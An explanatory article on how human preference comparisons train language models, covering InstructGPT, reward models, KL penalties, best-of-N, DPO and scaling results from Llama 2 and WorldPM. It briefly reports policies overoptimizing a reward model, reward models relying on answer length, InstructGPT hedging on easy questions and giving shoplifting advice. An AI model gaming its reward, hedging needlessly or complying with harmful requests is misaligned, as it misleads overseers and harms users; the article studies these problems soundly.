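# Scaling human preference data for instruction following in language models

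## How do human preference comparisons train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to train a language model to write responses that people like. For each comparison, a labeler, who may be a paid contractor or a volunteer, reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better one. These judgments make up the preference data.

Training models on human preference comparisons predates the chatbots that made the method famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task to train simulated robots and Atari players. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected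 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to open-ended requests from OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT, still the best-known example. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, collecting this data well now costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

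### Why predicting text is not enough

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model to give high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of internet text. A model with only this training treats a request as the beginning of a document to continue. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, the company's pretrained model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Instead of answering, GPT-3 might add similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. This is a reasonable guess about how a random web page would continue, since a page with one such request may well contain a list of them.

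A pretrained model often already has the ability to answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training after pretraining as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out. This training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new.

A user's stated intent is what the instruction says, such as to write a story about a wise frog in two paragraphs or less. Implied intent is what the user expects without saying, such as that the facts should be true and that the answer should serve the purpose behind the request. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to judge both. The labelers had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. Since they had not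 written the prompts, their guess could differ from what the user meant. Their priorities also depended on the researchers' guidance, which put helpfulness first for the training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A choice between two responses combines all these criteria into one judgment, so it does not record whether the preferred response kept to the two-paragraph limit or merely read better.

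### The three steps

InstructGPT's recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate them. The resulting model already answers questions instead of continuing with more questions. But as Stiennon and colleagues point out, imitation training doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, because both depart from the example text. It also pushes the model to reproduce the weak examples along with the strong ones.

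Developers next train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt and labelers rank them; Ouyang and colleagues did this for about 33,000 prompts. The developers then copy the fine-tuned model and replace its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, the score. They adjust the copy until the responses that labelers preferred tend to score higher than those ranked lower.

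In the last step, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that users will eventually talk to. It receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores the result. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than any group of people could judge, but Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions because they used a reward model for the rest.

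Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. Comparisons of responses from the current model or a closely related one are called on-policy data. Lambert considers this data particularly important because models' writing styles differ and a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. He adds that there is little public evidence for this.

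### Why compare instead of writing or scoring?

People can recognize things they cannot produce. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement by operating the robot's joints, or easily written a formula that rewards it. Similarly, a labeler who could not write a good sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is worse.

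Labelers could instead score each response out of 100, but people can be more accurate when they compare. This is true even though scores seem to carry more information, since two scores can be turned into a comparison but a comparison can't be turned into two scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 people, who either scored items or compared them, and the scores were later converted into orderings. People estimating distances between cities put 46% of pairs in the wrong order when they scored and 17% when they compared. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. People evidently don't compare by scoring both items and subtracting, and scores are also inconsistent between people, since one person's 70 can be another's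 50.

The task most like judging a chatbot's answers was rating advertising taglines, where comparisons lost nearly all their advantage over scores. Taglines have no right answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often people disagreed, which was 31% with scores and 29% with comparisons. Comparisons were still faster, taking a median of 251 seconds against 342. For matters of taste, then, the case for comparisons rests more on speed than on accuracy. Each comparison also yields only one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better overall only when their noise is low enough to make up for that.

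A comparison also doesn't measure absolute quality. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often incorrect; the labeler only judged it better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Many labeling interfaces ask how strongly the labeler prefers one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple choice between the two before training.

### Turning choices into scores

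The reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the labelers' choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. If one response scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap in Elo points between two players giving the odds of a game.

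Training the reward model minimizes a loss, which for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. Suppose A scores 1 point above B, which gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. If the labeler picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the labeler's choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger if the labeler picked B, because the model had given B the lower probability.

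The loss is lowest when the predicted percentage of labelers who prefer A equals the real one. If 73 of every 100 labelers prefer A, the average loss is 0.69 with no gap between the scores. It falls to 0.58 with a gap of 1, then rises to 0.86 with a gap of 3 because the 27 dissenting labels add so much loss. Given enough labels, the size of the gap therefore reflects how divided people are, even though each label is only a choice.

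This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Because labelers never compare answers to two different prompts, the data also can't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own written responses averaged 0.

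The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that a single score for each response can represent people's preferences. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, traces the idea of a single score to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, under which one number can represent a person's preferences if they meet several conditions. Real preferences mostly fail to meet these conditions. They change while people are labeling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can represent those preferences, because the three differences would all have to be positive but add up to zero.

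People also choose the wrong response by mistake. When two scores differ by 10, the formula gives the lower-scored response about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single careless click produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from such a click to about 3.

### Training the policy without letting it wander

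If the policy's only goal were a high score, it would find whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, the policy π earns

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π<sub>SFT</sub> is the model after supervised fine-tuning and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Take β = 0.1. A response that the policy writes ten times as often as the fine-tuned model did loses 0.23 points, and one that it writes a thousand times as often loses 0.69. The change pays only if the reward model scores the response sufficiently far above the alternatives.

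The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales the results so that they total 1 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so a mild preference among labelers turns into a near certainty in the model.

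Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for very different text. Second, it keeps some variety in the output. Without it, the policy would maximize its reward by always giving the single top-scoring answer to each prompt.

It is uncertain how much protection the KL penalty gives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large fixed reward model in place of human labelers so that they could measure "true" quality (the gold reward) throughout training. In their experiments, the penalty raised the learned reward model's score at a given KL divergence without a measurable gain in gold reward. Its effect on quality resembled that of stopping training early, though they warn that this could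 depend heavily on their settings. Stopping in time matters because the learned reward model's score can keep rising after the quality it stands for has stalled or begun to fall, a problem called overoptimization.

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the fine-tuned model writes N responses and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This needs no further training, but each answer takes N times as much computation to generate. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved two limits on this method. Its win rate against a single response from the same model, meaning the share of prompts on which its answer is preferred, is at most N/(N+1), because the single response has one chance in N+1 of being better than all N candidates. Its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is at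 most log N − (N−1)/N.

| N | Highest possible win rate | Highest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

Most of the benefit comes at small N, and the full win rate is reached only if people rank the responses exactly as the reward model does. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, does not always hold. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, whose divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large N becomes.

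Direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the policy's probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, serve as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty remains implicit through that starting model.

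### Four things that "more data" can mean

A developer can spend a larger labeling budget on more prompts, more responses per prompt, more labels per pair or more labelers. The reported total of comparisons doesn't show which of these grew.

A larger set of prompts covers more of the kinds of requests users make. In InstructGPT's comparison data, 45.6% of customer prompts asked the model to generate text and only 1.9% asked it to extract information from a passage, so a larger sample would help most with the rare requests. Collecting new comparisons also helps more than repeating old ones. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

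The number of comparisons grows fastest when labelers rank more responses to the same prompt. A labeler who ranks 4 responses produces 6 pairs, and one who ranks 9 produces 36, so InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would produce between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The pairs overlap heavily, because if A ranks above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit after a single pass, meaning it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

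Asking several people about the same pair reduces noise. If 73% of people favor A, a single label will wrongly favor B 27% of the time. The majority of three independent labels is wrong 18% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 13% of the time, though five labels cost five times as much as one. Unlike a single label, repeated labels also distinguish narrow majorities from large ones.

Finally, the same number of labels can come from a handful of people or from thousands. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40. To test whether the reward model had learned only these people's preferences, they split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in training. The drop is small, but all the labelers had passed the same screening test, so the result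 is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the preferences of people less like them.

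## What did the first large set of comparisons change about following instructions?

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for developers building software with its language models. Earlier researchers had trained language models on human comparisons for one kind of task at a time, usually summarization. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on whatever customers asked for, from advertisements to rap lyrics. Their results describe research models, and OpenAI says it trained the versions it offered to customers on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

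### Where the prompts came from

Labelers wrote the first instructions, along with example responses called demonstrations, because OpenAI's customers rarely wrote instructions. GPT-3 continued text, so customers gave it text to continue, such as a list of baby names that broke off at the third. OpenAI trained an early model on the labelers' instructions and demonstrations and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, then began sending instructions. OpenAI notified them that it could use their prompts for training.

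| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

So the demonstrations mostly answer invented prompts, while most of the comparisons use real ones. The 11,295 figure also overstates how varied the demonstrations are, because some labelers wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts from it by choosing different examples each time. For the customers' prompts, they removed near-duplicates and kept at most about 200 per customer. They tested the models only on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

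Nearly half of the customer prompts for the reward model asked for generated text. General questions made up 12.4%, while 11.2% asked for ideas, 8.4% were chats and 6.6% asked for a rewrite. Only 4.2% asked for a summary, the task that earlier researchers had studied most. About 26% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint, such as a length limit, so labelers had many chances to favor the response that obeyed one. At least 96% of the data was in English.

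The 40 or so labelers came from the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates had to agree with the researchers at least roughly 75% of the time when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and they had to write good answers to sensitive prompts. Selecting for agreement makes the labels more consistent but also closer to the researchers' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their preferences shaped the model, since they also wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

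### Why a ranking of nine is not 36 comparisons

For each prompt, labelers scored every response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the whole set of 4 to 9 responses. A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 comparisons, minus any ties. Ranking nine responses is much quicker than judging all 36 pairs one at a time, but it yields less information. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits, about as much as 18 independent comparisons. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 4.6 bits.

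The overlap between pairs also explains why shuffling them together made the reward model overfit. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the data, so a single pass trains the reward model on the same text repeatedly. The model can then lower its loss by memorizing that people usually prefer this text, without learning what makes it good. The model also overfit quickly when trained for more than one pass, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect within one pass.

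Once the researchers kept each prompt's pairs together, the reward model processed each response only once per pass and became much more accurate on new comparisons. They also averaged the pairs' losses, so a prompt with nine responses has the same weight as a prompt with four. The 33,000 prompts are therefore a better measure of the dataset's size than the hundreds of thousands of pairs they produced.

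### How much better were the answers?

Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 received few-shot prompting, a prefix with examples of the desired behavior. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and they used the reward model's scores to pick the winner.

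This training took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore conclude that OpenAI would gain more from this kind of training than from building a larger model, at least for its customers' tasks.

The test prompts could have been unfair to GPT-3, since they came from people who were using an early InstructGPT and wrote their prompts to suit it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

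A win rate doesn't show whether the preferred answer followed the instruction, but one of the yes-or-no questions was whether a response satisfied the constraints in its prompt. InstructGPT satisfied them more often than GPT-3 and missed the task altogether less often. In closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

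OpenAI's announcement gave slightly different figures, which combine the three model sizes. They include the model that had only supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so they show what each kind of data contributed.

| | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
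| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The demonstrations account for the whole reduction in invented facts. The model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone invented facts less than half as often as InstructGPT, so adding comparisons and reinforcement learning made this problem worse. This may be partly because short answers leave less room for invented facts, and labelers' demonstrations averaged only 38 tokens on the prompts that labelers wrote. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

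The result was the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The demonstrations did not improve the score, while the comparisons nearly doubled it. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models suggest why. An automatic grader marked 52% of the demonstrations-only model's answers as true, but almost half of those were uninformative, leaving only 27% both true and informative. For InstructGPT, 71% were true and 69% were both. A labeler comparing two answers would naturally mark down one that contained no information. The automatic grader did, however, exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning, as two of the test's creators told the researchers.

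### Why did a million public examples do worse?

Other researchers were already training models to follow instructions without collecting human comparisons. They added written instructions to existing academic datasets for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a film review. FLAN and T0 are two collections made this way. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and compared the two resulting models with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

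The researchers give two reasons. First, academic datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57%. Second, public datasets can't easily match the variety of requests that real users make. More examples from the same source would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward model score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

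Demonstrations account for part of this result, so it doesn't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations. The researchers compared each model with one trained only on InstructGPT's demonstrations. The FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, so training on about 13,000 demonstrations, without any comparisons, had already produced a better model than training on a million public examples. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the same demonstrations-only model. The relevance of the prompts and the quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal, and comparisons added to the gain. InstructGPT had an advantage in this test because its training prompts came mostly from the same source as the test prompts. A test on academic tasks could have ranked the models differently.

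### Losses on standard benchmarks

Reinforcement learning on customers' requests made the model worse at some tasks that customers rarely requested. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, and they worried that a high tax would lead people to choose more capable but less aligned models. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

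| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about a passage, often with numbers | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French–English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues adopted for the model they call InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, they kept training the policy to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. For a prompt *x*, a response *y* and a passage of pretraining text *z*, the policy tries to maximize the average of

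$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log \pi(z)$$

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The third rewards the policy for giving the pretraining text a high probability, and γ sets its weight. The researchers used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. Labelers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the third term.

This removed much of the loss. With examples in the prompt, the improved model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within 2 points of it on DROP, though it remained about 3 points worse on translation. The DROP scores in the table barely recovered, but reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss, because most of it had already appeared in the model trained only on demonstrations.

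A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy near its starting point, but it did not remove the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and measuring the penalty from the original GPT-3. The losses probably remained because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts never use. Pretraining text covers a much wider range. The mixture doubled the training time, however, and did not always prevent losses. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on both tests slipped slightly below GPT-3's.

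### Mistakes that remained

InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. It also hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed possible outcomes after a disclaimer that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from telling labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, which may have led the reward model to reward hedging in general. They attribute the acceptance of false premises to a shortage of such prompts in the training data.

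Performance also fell when requests combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when they asked for a summary with a fixed number of sentences. More comparisons of the same kind might not fix this, because a labeler who ranks two summaries by overall quality can reasonably prefer a well-written one with the wrong number of sentences.

InstructGPT also followed harmful requests more readily than GPT-3. It gave practical advice on stealing from a grocery store, whereas GPT-3 continued the prompt with similar questions. When researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the difference disappeared, and when they asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. This is roughly what one would expect, because the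 labelers had put helpfulness first when they ranked the training responses. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

The model seemed to have learned something general about instructions. It could answer questions about code and write a story in French, although the training data contained little of either. But when given a similar request in Swedish, it answered mostly in English. The researchers did not measure these abilities, and they chose the prompts to illustrate them, so the examples show only that such generalization sometimes happens.

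### Would the customers have agreed?

Most of these results depend on labelers judging other people's requests. The labelers marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear, and they couldn't see where a customer planned to use the answer. Many of them had also supplied the training data, so a high win rate could just mean that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of about 40 people.

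To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired new labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. The reward model also predicted the choices of labelers outside its training data almost as well as those of the labelers it had learned from. Its accuracy of about 70% was close to the rate at which the original labelers agreed with each other, which was 73%.

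These checks make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the new labelers came from the same two companies and followed similar instructions, so they are a weak substitute for the customers. Nobody asked the customers who had written the prompts which answers they preferred. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees.

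### Comparisons or simply more data?

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the demonstrations-only model is the study's best evidence that comparisons helped, but the study didn't test comparisons against an equal amount of other work. InstructGPT was trained on the demonstrations plus rankings for 33,000 more prompts, followed by reinforcement learning on another 31,000. The gap would presumably have been smaller if the labelers had spent their ranking hours writing more demonstrations, but we can't tell from the study how much smaller.

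Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran the missing experiment on newer and smaller models. They fixed the total number of training examples at several sizes, from 100 to 20,000, and at each size varied the share of demonstrations from all to none. They repeated this for four tasks (summarization, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school mathematics), in more than 1,000 training runs. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best results usually came when most of them were comparisons. On every task except precise instructions, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

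Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly, particularly in mathematics. The pretrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and it did not learn from comparisons to set out its reasoning in the required format. When Raghavendra and colleagues spent just under a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first, scores on the mathematics test rose by 15–20%. The model seems to learn what kind of answer to give from a small set of demonstrations, and comparisons can then improve those answers.

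OpenAI's mixture was sensible by this standard. Of the roughly 46,000 prompts that labelers worked on, 28% had demonstrations and the rest had rankings. The match is only approximate, because one ranking takes more work than one comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues also used direct preference optimization. Their main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. When they generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison ($0.0023 against $0.0011), which would favor comparisons further.

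Ouyang and colleagues varied the size of the policy, the strength of the KL penalty, the amount of pretraining text and the length of training, but they did not test the effect of the number of comparisons. Policies of all three sizes learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on the full set of rankings. The researchers trained reward models on less data only in the test across groups of labelers, where each model used about four-fifths of the data. InstructGPT's results therefore do not show whether the first 3,000 prompts supplied nearly all the benefit or whether another 300,000 would have doubled it.

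## How does a reward model's accuracy grow with the number of comparisons?

Researchers measure the effect of more comparisons by training a reward model on increasing amounts of preference data and testing each version on held-out comparisons. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The published results seem to conflict. In some studies every doubling of the data helped, while in others extra data made no difference or made the reward model worse.

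### About one point per doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. A developer would therefore need about three times as much data to match the gain from doubling the model size. Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in 2022, with a roughly constant gain for each doubling.

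With a constant gain per doubling, each extra point of accuracy takes more comparisons than the last. Ten times as much data is 3.3 doublings, which would add about 3.7 points if the trend held. Stiennon and colleagues would have needed another 576,000 comparisons to gain those points, and their first 64,000 had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time. The trend also doesn't extend to very small datasets. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

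Accuracy also has an upper limit, because the test labels come from people who disagree. Labelers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair of summaries divided people in the same proportion, that agreement rate would mean 83% of people preferred one summary in each pair, so a reward model that always picked the majority's favorite would be right 83% of the time. If people were instead unanimous about 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 72% of the time, but even a perfect reward model would be right only 72% of the time.

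The real limit lies between these two figures. Stiennon and colleagues report that their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single person. It could have had anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points left to gain. At 1.1 points per doubling, gaining 10 points would take more than 30 million comparisons.

### Llama 2: more data and harder choices

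Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for its chat model in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Labelers wrote their own prompts and chose between responses from two versions of the model. They also rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used these comparisons and some public datasets to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

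Accuracy kept rising as the batches accumulated and had not leveled off by the end. Larger reward models were also more accurate with the same amount of data. But the final average accuracies look low for models trained on so many comparisons.

| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
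| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models did little better than guessing. This is a minor failing, since the labelers were often unsure about these pairs too, and confusing two nearly equal responses does the policy little harm. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

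The average depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains. If each of the four ratings made up a quarter of the test, the helpfulness model's average would be 66%. If 10% of the pairs had the top rating, 20% the next, 30% the third and 40% the last, the same model would average 62%. That 4-point drop is nearly as much as four doublings of the data would add at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured.

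At Meta, labelers more often had to choose between two good responses as the chat model improved, and the share of close calls rose sharply. A developer who tested each week's reward model only on that week's comparisons could see accuracy fall even as the reward models got better at judging any given pair.

Touvron and colleagues instead built their test set from 1,000 comparisons held back from every batch. This keeps the mix of ratings fixed but puts the early reward models at a disadvantage. The first few weeks' training data contained no responses from the later chat models, and labelers were also writing harder prompts by then. So part of the improvement probably came from training data that better matched the test, and the study can't separate this from the effect of more data.

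The strength ratings were useful in training as well. Touvron and colleagues changed the reward model's loss for each comparison to

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)}}$$

where *m* is a margin that depends on the rating. In one version it was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. If the chosen response scores 3 points higher, the loss without a margin is only 0.05, so the model has little reason to widen the gap. With a margin of 3, the loss is 0.69 and training pushes the scores further apart. This raised accuracy on the clearest helpfulness comparisons from 79.1% to 80.7% and the average from 62.5% to 62.9%. A smaller margin raised the average to 63.0%. At the summarization project's rate, that half point is worth almost half a doubling of the data, and it required no new comparisons.

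### Fifteen million forum votes

Paying labelers for ten times as many comparisons as Meta collected would be very expensive. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. This produced about 15 million comparisons, on which they trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

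They tested these models on 12 datasets, none of which came from the forums, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss instead of accuracy. The results depended on what the models had to judge.

| What the test measures | Example of a pair | Effect of more forum data |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deceptive features | A good answer and a polished one with a factual error | Loss fell steadily for all three model sizes |
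| Objective knowledge | A correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem | Loss fell on all six tests for the largest model, but on none for the smallest |
| Subjective preference | Two chatbot answers and a user's choice between them | Loss soon leveled off or rose for all three sizes |

The reward models first learned to prefer the longer answer as a shortcut. Voters favor longer answers somewhat, but the models relied on length more than the voters did. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer and only 57% of those in which voters preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the first group held steady while accuracy on the second kept rising. Larger models also relied less on length.

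This is a good explanation for the steady improvement on deceptive answers, which often look impressive but are wrong or off topic. A model can learn the shortcut from a few thousand typical pairs, but it needs many exceptions to learn when the shortcut fails. The summarization reward model had the same weakness. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

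Votes can teach a reward model that people prefer correct answers, but the model still has to recognize which answer is correct. On tests of objective knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming problems and on following instructions, but its loss rose on graduate-level science questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to prefer correct answers requires a large model. Their results fit this, but the larger models presumably also began with more knowledge from pretraining, and the experiment doesn't show whether size would help without it.

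The explanations are less convincing for subjective preference. The three tests used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and feedback from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models and these judges favored different styles. The forum-trained models were gradually losing their preference for long, heavily formatted answers, while the people and GPT-4 may have kept theirs.

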